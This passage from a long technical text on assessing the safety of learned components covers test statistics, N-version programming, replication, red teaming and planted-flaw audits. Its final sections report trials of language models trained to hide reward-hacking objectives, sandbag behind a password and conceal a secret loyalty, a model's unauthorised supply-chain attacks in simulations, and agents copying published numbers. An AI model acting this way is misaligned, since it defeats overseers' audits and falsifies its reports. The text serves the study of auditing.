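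### Independent cases, correct answers and an unchanged system

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 460,500 of them in a little over four hours, and a careless developer could present one afternoon's flying as proof of a 1 in 100,000 error rate. Most of those pictures are near-copies of their neighbours and add no evidence. Whole landings are much better, but still not perfectly independent. If the landings come in groups of ten that share a runway, weather and therefore a result, 460,500 of them are worth only about 46,050 independent tests, which support an error rate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

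*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may not be independent, a long enough run without failures undermines confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found the same pattern, in which confidence first rises with each success and later falls towards zero. A very long run of successes is consistent with a reliable system, but also with an unreliable one that has only met easy conditions. Counting successes cannot distinguish the two, so testers have to show that conditions varied.

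Testing also requires a test oracle, the person or system that decides whether each result was right. For the runway camera, the oracle might be a precise satellite position combined with a survey of the runway. If the oracle misses a tenth of dangerous errors at random, testers see only nine-tenths of the true failure rate. After 460,500 landings with no recorded errors, they can then claim a failure rate of 1 in 90,000 rather than 1 in 100,000, and would need about 511,700 landings to restore the original claim.

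That correction is modest, and it applies only if the misses are random and their rate is known. An oracle that always misses one kind of error is much worse. If the survey puts one runway three metres too far to the left, and the training labels came from the same survey, the network can repeat the mistake at every landing there and pass every time. An oracle can also raise false alarms. One that does so once in 100,000 landings would produce four or five false failures during the test. Engineers would have to investigate each one, and they would have a strong incentive to dismiss a real failure as another false alarm.

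The record also needs to include what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor in a driverless car that can fail by braking when it should not or by failing to brake when it should. An assessor may believe that the monitor is reliable and still think it possible that it never makes one of these errors. In their conservative analysis, one failure of a known kind can then reduce the assessor's confidence to zero, and later successes cannot restore it. The same calculation gives a much more favorable result if it ignores the kind of failure. Leaving out detail can therefore make a result look better than it should, even when the assessor is trying to be cautious.

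A test result applies only to the version tested. Developers retrain networks often, and a retrained network may lose an ability that the old one had. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more test miles a driverless car needs if its developer installs a new version after 69 million miles without a death. If the new version is certain to be no less safe, it needs none. With 99% confidence that it is no less safe, it needs about 19 million. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed, because the first version's strong prior does not carry over. Reviewers could often read a change to conventional software and see what it affected, but retraining may alter every weight in a network.

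### Driverless cars

The number of miles needed to prove a driverless car safe was once an argument against relying on road tests. The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Using the ordinary formula, Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years. Zhao and colleagues calculated that the distance would fall to 69 million miles given 90% prior confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than people, and rise to 476 million given 10%.

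Commercial fleets have since covered distances that test fleets could not. Waymo, the largest American operator, had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. That distance was still too short to show whether its fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national death rate, human drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths over the same distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had about a 25% chance of causing none.

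Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide better evidence. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). They took the human rate from police reports in the areas where Waymo operates, left out motorways, and adjusted for where in each city its cars drive most.

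The researchers worked for Waymo, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard. Police never hear of many minor crashes, so the comparison for less serious injuries depends partly on an estimate of how many are missing. Waymo also changed its software over those miles, so the result covers a series of versions. Even so, the fall in serious injuries is too large for these problems to explain easily, and it is evidence that a learned system can outperform people at a task nobody knows how to specify fully.

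Crash statistics are weaker evidence about particular situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 cases. No child was hurt, so none of this raised the injury rate. These statistics count only failures that cause harm, so a car can break the rule around school buses many times before they record a failure.

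### AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration also accepts learned components mainly because of how they perform. It clears most AI devices by comparing them with a product already on the market. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled software asks manufacturers to test the device on data that is separate from the training data and representative of the intended patients, and to report results for subgroups with confidence intervals. This is close to statistical acceptance testing, but it allows error rates that would be unacceptable in an aircraft.

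In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They set the pass marks in advance and enrolled 900 patients at ordinary clinics. Specialists at a separate reading centre provided the reference diagnoses. The program detected 87.2% of patients with disease, against a pass mark of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

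The program therefore missed about one sick patient in eight. That can be acceptable in a screening test that patients repeat every year, particularly when many would otherwise have no eye examination. A few hundred patients are enough to measure an error rate of that size. The trial works as an acceptance test because the claim is modest, the trial patients resemble later ones, and the oracle is more accurate than the program.

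Many devices reach the market with less evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and most involved products with no reported clinical validation. Recalls are a crude measure, because some involve faults in ordinary software and a device can perform badly for years without being recalled. But early recalls suggest that testing before clearance missed problems that soon appeared in use.

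Performance can also change after clearance, when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. The FDA lets manufacturers agree on certain updates with it in advance, including how they will retest the device, so they don't need a new application for each update. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in clinics and detect a decline. Without a reliable way to do that, a hospital may know how accurate a device was on patients in the manufacturer's tests but not how accurate it is on the hospital's own patients.

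## Independent replication

A hospital can find out how accurate a device is on its own patients by repeating the device's accuracy test on them. This kind of independent replication is useful to reviewers who can't read a network, because two parties can compare results without knowing how the network produced them. Their agreement is weaker evidence the more the second party borrowed from the first.

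### Four ways to repeat the work

Suppose the developer of the runway camera reports 460,500 landings without a dangerous error, and an outside assessor wants to check the result. The assessor could do any of four things that people call replication.

| What the assessor does | Errors this can expose | Errors this would repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the developer's tests on the same network | A misreported result, or a test of a different network from the one on the aircraft | Anything wrong with the test images, the correct answers or the scoring program |
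| Repeats the analysis from the developer's test records | Miscalculations, landings left out without good reason, near-copies counted as separate tests | Anything wrong in the records themselves |
| Tests the network on new landings | Overlap between training and test images, conditions that the developer left out | Errors in the runway survey, if the assessor uses the same one |
| Builds a second network and compares the two | Mistakes peculiar to the first network | Mistakes that both builders are prone to |

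*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) distinguishes reproduction, in which someone obtains the published results with the authors' code, from replication, in which someone obtains them with a program written from the description alone. Asking an AI agent to translate the authors' code into another language does not count as replication, since the agent can copy mistakes from the original.

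Some errors remain however many times a study's original code is rerun. López-Moreno and colleagues cite a survey that found 648 papers with data leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into the training. This can happen when neighbouring frames of the same runway film are split between the training and test sets. Everyone who reruns code with this flaw will get the same inflated score.

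New data can expose a leak, and it can also show that a medical device has learned the wrong thing. Suppose a developer photographed most of the diseased eyes at a specialist clinic and most of the healthy ones at high-street opticians, which use a different camera. The network could score very well by recognising the camera. Rerunning the test wouldn't reveal this, but a hospital that photographs all its patients with one camera would soon find the program useless. If the hospital checked the program against diagnoses from the same doctors who labelled the training pictures, it would still miss any mistake those doctors habitually make.

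### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Building second components has the longest experimental record, because engineers once hoped it would produce very reliable software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. Some supporters also hoped to make testing easier by running two versions on a huge number of cases and treating every agreement as a correct answer, which would remove the need for a test oracle. Both ideas fail if the versions make the same mistakes.

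In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor, using 15 geometrical conditions such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the same test would not filter the same fault out of all of them.

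Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the 27 never failed, and the average failure rate was about 1 in 1,400. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, when only about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two cases, eight of the 27 failed at once.

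One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases. A California program failed on all of them, although it failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases overall.

The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. That fault interacted differently with the rest of each program, so one failed 231 times and another 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did. The programmers had misunderstood the same geometry and arithmetic, and Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

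The students worked on only one problem, their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students had little experience outside their courses. But the most experienced real-time programmer among them wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

### The critics

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said that the programmers had worked casually and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. In their own six-version experiment, which they considered more disciplined, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

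Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. In their own programs, seemingly unrelated faults in quite different parts of the code had caused failures on the same input. The UCLA team had published neither failure rates nor a test of independence. The 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the students had done their own testing. As for discipline, the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

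The strongest evidence in the reply came from a NASA group that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The group did the same analysis on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics may still have been right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, but at the time nobody had compared processes in a controlled experiment. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures were not complete enough for life-critical software.

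They also never concluded that extra versions are useless. In their reply, they put the average failure rate of three programs with a majority vote at about 1 in 25,000, a large improvement on 1 in 1,400 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in 900,000, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

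### Why separate work does not mean separate failures

A model published a year earlier explains the result. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a large population of programmers who could each write the program. For any input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on it. An easy input has a θ near zero, and a hard one has a higher θ. Choosing two programmers at random makes their work independent, so both programs fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that arise in use, the chance that both fail is

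p² + variance of θ

where p is the average failure rate of one program. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never occur in practice.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard and 10% of programmers get them wrong, while everyone gets the other 99% right. On average, a program then fails on one in 1,000 inputs.

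| | If failures were independent | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 1,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
| Two programs both fail | 1 in a million | 100 in a million |
| At least two of three fail | about 3 in a million | 280 in a million |

The programs were written independently, but if the first one fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second program's chance of failing on it is 10% instead of 0.1%. Adding more versions can even make failure more likely. If 60% of programmers got the hard inputs wrong, one program would fail on 0.6% of all inputs and a majority of three would fail on about 0.65%, because the vote on hard inputs would usually go to the wrong answer.

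The variance of θ is hard to measure when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the failure rates life-critical systems need, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Someone who multiplies two failure rates of 10⁻⁵ to claim 10⁻¹⁰ therefore leaves out the variance, which is probably the term that matters most.

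### Comparing versions against reading them

*An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection*, by Lim and colleagues in South Korea, later used four of the 27 programs to compare replication directly with inspection. Three two-person teams inspected each program, and the researchers compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on the same code. In that experiment, comparing versions exposed 11 faults. Programmers who read the code and then added checks to catch errors as it ran also found 11, seven of them while reading. The inspectors found 14, including all but one of the faults that comparing versions had exposed.

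One of the 14 faults went undetected through more than 1.1 million tests. A slope calculation used the wrong one of two nearly equal numbers, which did harm only in rare circumstances that had never come up. A second version might have exposed the fault, but only on an input that triggered it, while a person reading the code could find it without such an input.

These figures somewhat overstate how well inspection works, because they pool the findings of three teams. A single team found on average fewer than half of the known faults, and the teams reported three pieces of correct code as faulty. Even so, pairs of people with no previous experience of the method did at least as well as a comparison that required writing the whole program again. Reviewers cannot inspect a learned component in this way, so they have to rely on the comparison.

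### Several analysts, one plant

Risk analysts can also check each other's work by analysing the same plant data. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave teams the same problems, drawn from realistic cases, and compared their answers. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four of these exercises, on system reliability, common cause failures, human reliability and accident sequences.

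*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) reports that ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. They had to estimate the probability that parts meant to back each other up would fail together, which is the hardware version of Knight and Leveson's problem. For example, a bad batch of bearings can stop all of a system's supposedly independent pumps.

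*Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human reliability. Their answers varied considerably, partly because some teams split the operators' work into much finer steps than others. The organisers needed three rounds before the analyses were similar enough to compare. Any replication can run into this problem, because two figures with the same name can measure different things.

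A later exercise, also involving the Joint Research Centre, gives a better idea of the numbers. *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, by Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, describes how teams from several countries analysed one ammonia storage plant. Six teams estimated how often a pressurised tank would rupture, and some of their estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. They had used different data sources, taken different figures from the same source and interpreted the plant data differently. All the teams identified the most severe accidents, although no two used exactly the same method. Each team also listed some accidents that other teams had left out.

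The organisers allowed only one visit to the plant and passed all questions through coordinators, so the spread may be larger than in ordinary practice. But a factor of ten separates a runway network that meets its target of 10⁻⁵ from one that misses it badly. A regulator who receives only one team's estimate cannot see this spread.

Close agreement would not have proved the teams right either. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) compares the problem to marking essays. Two examiners may give the same grade because both recognised good work, or because both like neat handwriting. Finding out which requires a measure of quality that does not come from the examiners.

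### Second versions written or trained by machine

Cost used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and people have begun experimenting with many implementations of a single specification.

Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests caution, because θ depends on the population of programmers, and that population may be very narrow if one language model writes every version. Suppose the language model misinterprets the specification in the same way each time, so that every version fails on the same 1 in 1,000 inputs. Each version is as reliable as in the earlier example, but a vote among 27 of them is no more reliable than a single version, because they always fail together. Language models from different companies may do better, but only to the extent that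 they have learned different things. If they learned geometry from the same web pages, they may all omit the 180-degree case.

An assessor can measure how often two models make mistakes on the same questions by giving both a test with known answers. Suppose each gets 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about ten questions. If they are both wrong on 60, the second model correctly answers only 40 of the 100 questions the first got wrong. It also matters whether they give the same wrong answer, because that looks like confirmation, whereas a disagreement would show that at least one model is wrong.

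Networks that process images can share causes of failure even when their developers have copied nothing from each other. Two companies may build runway cameras without any contact, yet start from the same publicly available network, buy footage from the same supplier and take runway positions from the same survey. Working separately is therefore a poor guarantee that their networks will make different mistakes. A reviewer would learn more from a list of everything the two projects had in common, which people can still read.

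### How well published AI results hold up

Academic papers are the best place to see how replication of AI tests works in practice, because many authors publish their code. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) started with 742 papers that the machine learning conference ICML had singled out that year. Only 241 came with code and were not purely theoretical. The researchers randomly sampled 50 of these, dropped those with unavailable materials, excessive computing needs or closed models, and kept 36. Under the protocol, five people were to rerun each experiment separately, with help from AI agents.

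| Outcome | Share of 1,463 results |
|---|---|
| Compatible with the published figure | 70.3% |
| The experiment ran but gave an incompatible figure | 12.5% |
| Missing materials or faulty code prevented a run | 12.7% |
| Too much computing power needed, or access restricted | 4.4% |

These papers were well regarded and had already passed several filters, so the success rate for published AI research as a whole is probably lower. Compatibility is also a fairly generous standard. In 328 of the 1,029 compatible results, the five reruns differed by more than 10% of the published score, which made it easier for that score to fall within their range.

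Wang and colleagues then gave those 1,029 results to four AI models working as agents. With the original code, the agents reproduced 76.4% of the results on average. An AI agent then prepared a tidier package for each paper, with repaired code, installation instructions, scripts to launch each experiment and a guide that explained every choice. With these packages, the average rose to 92.6%, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 21.6 percentage points to 3.9. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from poor packaging and did not cast doubt on the results. However, the packages make the replication less independent, because an agent that follows somebody else's repairs will repeat any mistake in them.

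Matching the published number is not enough, since the agents could see it in the paper. Wang and colleagues used a separate AI auditor to check that each figure came from a new run. This precaution is sensible, since agents that lacked the necessary materials sometimes returned the numbers printed in the paper, according to a study cited in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026).

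Dong and colleagues had an AI agent check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers before a conference published them. Only 48 checks succeeded at first. The agent judged that 68 of the other 85 gave no reason to ask the authors for anything, for example because the data were private or the full experiment would take too long. Three of the successful checks still led to a question for the authors. Human reviewers approved 20 requests for clarification or repair, and the authors' responses were enough to close all of them, although some results were still not fully reproduced.

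A failed replication is weak evidence until someone finds out why it failed, because the replicator may have made the mistake. Dong and colleagues mention an initiative that publicly called a paper's result incorrect, then had to withdraw the claim because its reproduction had compared running times in different units.

### Proving that a test took place

Outsiders sometimes cannot rerun a test because the developer will not release the network or the data. Li (2025), in *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, proposes a partial solution for academic papers. Researchers run their code on a rented computer whose processor keeps the code in an area of memory that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor then issues a signed certificate tied to a digital fingerprint of the exact code. Anyone can check the certificate in a fraction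 of a second without seeing the data.

Li had high school students try this on papers published in the journal *Management Science*. Most succeeded after a short introduction, at an average cost of $1.35 to $1.80 per paper. Failures usually occurred because the authors' packages were missing software.

For the runway camera, the certificate would have to cover the network's weights, the test images and the scoring program. A reviewer could then confirm that the reported result came from this network and this test, and that the network on the aircraft has the same fingerprint. That rules out some kinds of fraud and many honest mix-ups. But a certificate can't show that the test was good. A certified run on leaked images would be just as misleading as an uncertified one, and Li points out that a certificate does not establish that the code does what the paper describes.

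A certificate also does not show how many other tests the developer ran. A developer can certify tests of many inadequate networks, submit the certificate for one that passed by luck, and delete the rest. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to register each test before it starts and to account for every one.

### What replication can do for the runway camera

Rerunning the developer's test and reworking its figures take little effort, and an assessor should do both. But neither can correct the survey that puts one runway three metres too far to the left, so somebody also has to measure the runway again.

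A second network could help on ordinary flights, which have no precise survey equipment to judge each landing. Engineers would run both networks on the same film and investigate every disagreement. Suppose that in 30% of the cases where the first network makes a dangerous error, the second makes nearly the same one, perhaps because both mistake a wet taxiway for the runway. The comparison would miss those errors, so the developer would need about 658,000 landings without a disagreement, instead of 460,500, to support the original claim.

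The 30% figure would be hard to establish. At the target rate, the first network makes five dangerous errors in about 500,000 landings. Even if the second network got all five right, the true share of the first network's errors that it repeats could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Engineers can reduce this share by training the second network on different film with a separate survey, or by using a different kind of sensor, but they would have little direct evidence of how much it had fallen. Running the second network on the aircraft as a permanent check raises the same difficulty, as well as others that concern the design of guards.

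New landings are the most informative option, and an outside team can learn from them without repeating the whole acceptance test. Suppose the team records 3,000 landings at airports and in weather of its own choosing, within the limits the developer has set, and measures the runways itself. If it sees no errors, it can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate in those conditions is below about 1 in 1,000. It would learn much more from a single dangerous error, because a network that met the target in those conditions would have only about a 3% chance of making one in 3,000 landings. The developer would then need to explain the error. Outside teams can improve their chances of finding an error by looking for the landings most likely to go wrong, as adversarial review does.

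## Adversarial review

Adversarial review rewards reviewers for showing that a safety claim is false. They may be paid for each serious flaw they find, gain a reputation, or hold a job in which refuting a claim counts as success. They look for cases where the claim seems weakest. With the runway camera, they might skip hundreds of thousands of easy landings and film one airport where a wet taxiway shines beside the runway at sunset. By contrast, an assessor who replicates a test repeats the developer's work and compares results, and an acceptance tester draws cases at random so that the failure rate in the test matches the rate in service.

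This makes failures easier to find but harder to interpret. Suppose the reviewers discover that when the taxiway is wet and the sun is low, the network mistakes the taxiway for the runway in half of all landings. If 1 landing in 10,000 happens in these conditions, these landings alone give a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, five times the target. If only 1 in a million does, the network may still meet the target. The fault is real either way, but the reviewers need the operational profile to judge how much it matters.

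Incentives matter because most people involved in a safety case want its claim to be true. The Nimrod's independent adviser would have had good reason to read the manufacturer's reports if its job had been to find open hazards.

### Attacking the argument

Reviewers can challenge a safety case without inspecting the component. Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing challengers explicitly to find flaws in the developer's reasoning and record them as defeaters. Some challengers should come from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

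Challengers have an advantage when every step of a safety argument must hold, because they need to find only one that fails. Barrett and colleagues examined a small piece of a safety case that depended on all seven of its components, and calculated that 95% confidence in the piece required 99.3% confidence in each component. If a developer is only 95% sure of each of seven independent steps, there is about a 30% chance that at least one is wrong. Barrett and colleagues add that an argument might be stronger if several different lines of reasoning supported the same claim.

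This kind of attack takes little effort and works on components that nobody can read, but it can show only that a claim lacks support. A runway network trained without pictures of snow might still handle snow well, and somebody has to test it to find out.

### Attacking the component

Engineers call an attack on the component itself red teaming. With a language model, the red team usually writes prompts meant to get dangerous help from the model despite its safeguards, and a prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. According to the business magazine Raconteur, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made 1.8 million attempts to jailbreak 22 models. It identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours and found that every model was vulnerable.

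One jailbreak is enough to refute a claim that a model's safeguards cannot be broken. The totals, roughly one harmful behaviour for every 30 attempts, are much weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the ratio depends on how skilled and persistent the testers were, and few ordinary users try to break a model.

Red teams also check whether a model misbehaves without being asked to. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

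A red team that finds nothing is harder to learn from, because the component may be sound or the team may have been rushed, badly equipped or unlucky. To tell these apart, reviewers need to know how often the team finds a flaw when there is one.

### Planting a flaw

An ordinary review can't show what share of flaws reviewers find, because nobody knows how many there were. Porter and colleagues ran into this problem at Lucent. In a planted-flaw trial, the organisers put a known flaw into a component, keep it secret from the reviewers, and see whether they find it. The share of planted flaws that reviewers find is their detection rate. A good trial also includes sound components, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects every component would get a perfect score.

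*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an influential trial of this kind in AI. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective. A reward-hacking model pursues the score that training rewards, even where that departs from what people wanted. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective, because the trial would be too easy if the model confessed when asked.

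Four teams then investigated the model with different levels of access and without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Asking the model about the objective directly never worked, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), while tools for analysing the network's internal activity could recover it. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which the auditor makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it may reveal things it has learned not to admit in its own replies.

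Three of the four teams found the flaw, which is encouraging, but the trial tested only one flaw in one model. Even if the teams had been equally well equipped, the result would be compatible with a detection rate from about 20% to 99%. The trial also included no models without the flaw, so it could not show how often such teams raise false alarms.

### Innocent models among the guilty

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) filled that gap in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, with discouraging results. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could, which might hide a dangerous ability from evaluators. A red team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them suspicious habits, such as overusing double negatives.

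A second team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three sound models of sandbagging.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to make a sandbagging model show its full ability, and the team identified the sandbagger they had missed. But training sometimes improved the sound models too, and the team still got only two of the five models right. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, counting five from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

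### Trials with an AI auditor

Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat a trial once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so they could run the same trial many times. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

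The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations by chatting with the models. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, outside the usual conversation format. These figures don't show how often the agent would wrongly report a behaviour in a sound model, because it was allowed a generous ten guesses and every model had something to find.

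The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, depending on how the models had been trained. Reviewers therefore can't assume that a detection rate measured for one auditor and one kind of flaw will hold in another review.

### Which kinds of access help

Access to the weights did not consistently help. In the easiest group, tools for inspecting the network's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models with the more robust training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. The agent often failed to use what the tools revealed. For example, one model tended to fake solutions to impossible programming problems. A tool detected internal signals related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable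 auditor might make better use of the same access.

Knowing what to look for made a much bigger difference in the experiments by Lamerton and Roger. They trained models to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as sabotage or political violence, if the user held extreme views and the act would benefit a particular politician. In other conversations the models behaved normally. Auditors who could only converse with the models tried five techniques, and none exposed a model's loyalty to the politician unless the auditor knew which politician it favoured. Knowing what kind of user would trigger the behaviour did not help.

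Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the most successful combination of technique and model exposed the loyalty in five of 30 attempts (17%). An auditor needs only one success to become suspicious. But in a real audit nobody would supply the name, and trying every plausible politician with every plausible trigger would take far too many tests.

Access to the training data did expose some of the conversations planted to teach the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger asked an AI monitor to rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each training set were. In a set where 12.5% of the conversations were planted, seven received the highest rating, and five of those were planted. In a set with about 3%, three received it, and one was planted. Samples of that size would contain about twelve and three planted conversations on average, so the monitor probably gave its highest rating to fewer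 than half of them, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger caution that a more sophisticated attacker could write training data that looks harmless.

The best detection rate comes from medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, so that someone with a 50% risk appeared to have 27%. Others treated an established risk factor as protective, or had a sudden jump in risk at some age or blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times. It could only submit data for patients and read the predictions, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws.

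It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models (96%, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%). The interval is wide because each model was audited three times, and audits of the same model are not independent. A conventional script, written by people who knew the three kinds of flaw, found the flaw in all 24 models.

The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 that Liu and Yang could check, 60%, or six or seven per audit, failed a test they had set in advance. Most of these described something that was in the model but too small to count. About 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not there. This is a common result of rewarding people, or instructing software, to find problems, and somebody has to sort through the reports, as with the inspectors' lists at Lucent.

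| Trial | What the organisers planted | Auditor and access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | A hidden objective in one language model | Four human teams with different access | Three teams found it |
| Taylor and colleagues | Deliberate underperformance in two of five models | One human team, with access to internal activity | One of five classified correctly; two of five once the team could train the models |
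| Sheshadri and colleagues | One of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models | AI agent, conversation only | 35.5% found; 58.0% with the best tool |
| Lamerton and Roger | Secret loyalty to a politician | Conversation only, politician unknown | 0% of attempts |
| Liu and Yang | One error in each of 24 stroke models | AI auditor, predictions only | 96% found |

The stroke models were probably easier to audit because each had only 25 inputs, which an auditor can vary one or two at a time. An auditor was also likely to run into the flaws, since the underestimated groups, for example, made up 6% to 13% of patients. The runway camera is more like the secret loyalty in both respects, because its input is millions of pixels and a flaw that shows up in as few as 1 in 100,000 landings could make it miss its target.

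### What a clean report is worth

A reviewer can use the auditors' detection rate to estimate how likely a component is to have a serious flaw when an audit finds nothing. Suppose that 20% of components like this one have a serious flaw, and that the auditors find 70% of serious flaws. Out of 100 components, 20 have a serious flaw and the auditors catch 14. The other six get a clean report, as do the 80 sound components. So 6 of the 86 components with clean reports, or about 7%, have a serious flaw.

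More generally, if π is the prior chance of a serious flaw and d is the detection rate, the chance that one remains after a clean report is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

| Detection rate | Remaining chance if the prior is 20% | Remaining chance if the prior is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1% | 4% |
| 70% | 7% | 23% |
| 58% | 10% | 30% |
| 35.5% | 14% | 39% |
| 0% | 20% | 50% |

A clean report from a weak auditor lowers the chance of a serious flaw only slightly, from 20% to 14% at a detection rate of 35.5%. Even a good auditor's clean report isn't enough to clear a component that was doubtful to begin with. If half of all such components are flawed, a 23% chance of a flaw remains.

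A second team helps if it misses different flaws from the first. If it finds 70% of the flaws that the first team overlooked, two clean reports reduce the chance that a flaw remains to about 2%. If both teams use the same techniques and the second finds only 20% of those flaws, the chance is still nearly 6%. Eckhardt and Lee's point about programmers also applies to auditors, since some flaws are hard for everyone to find.

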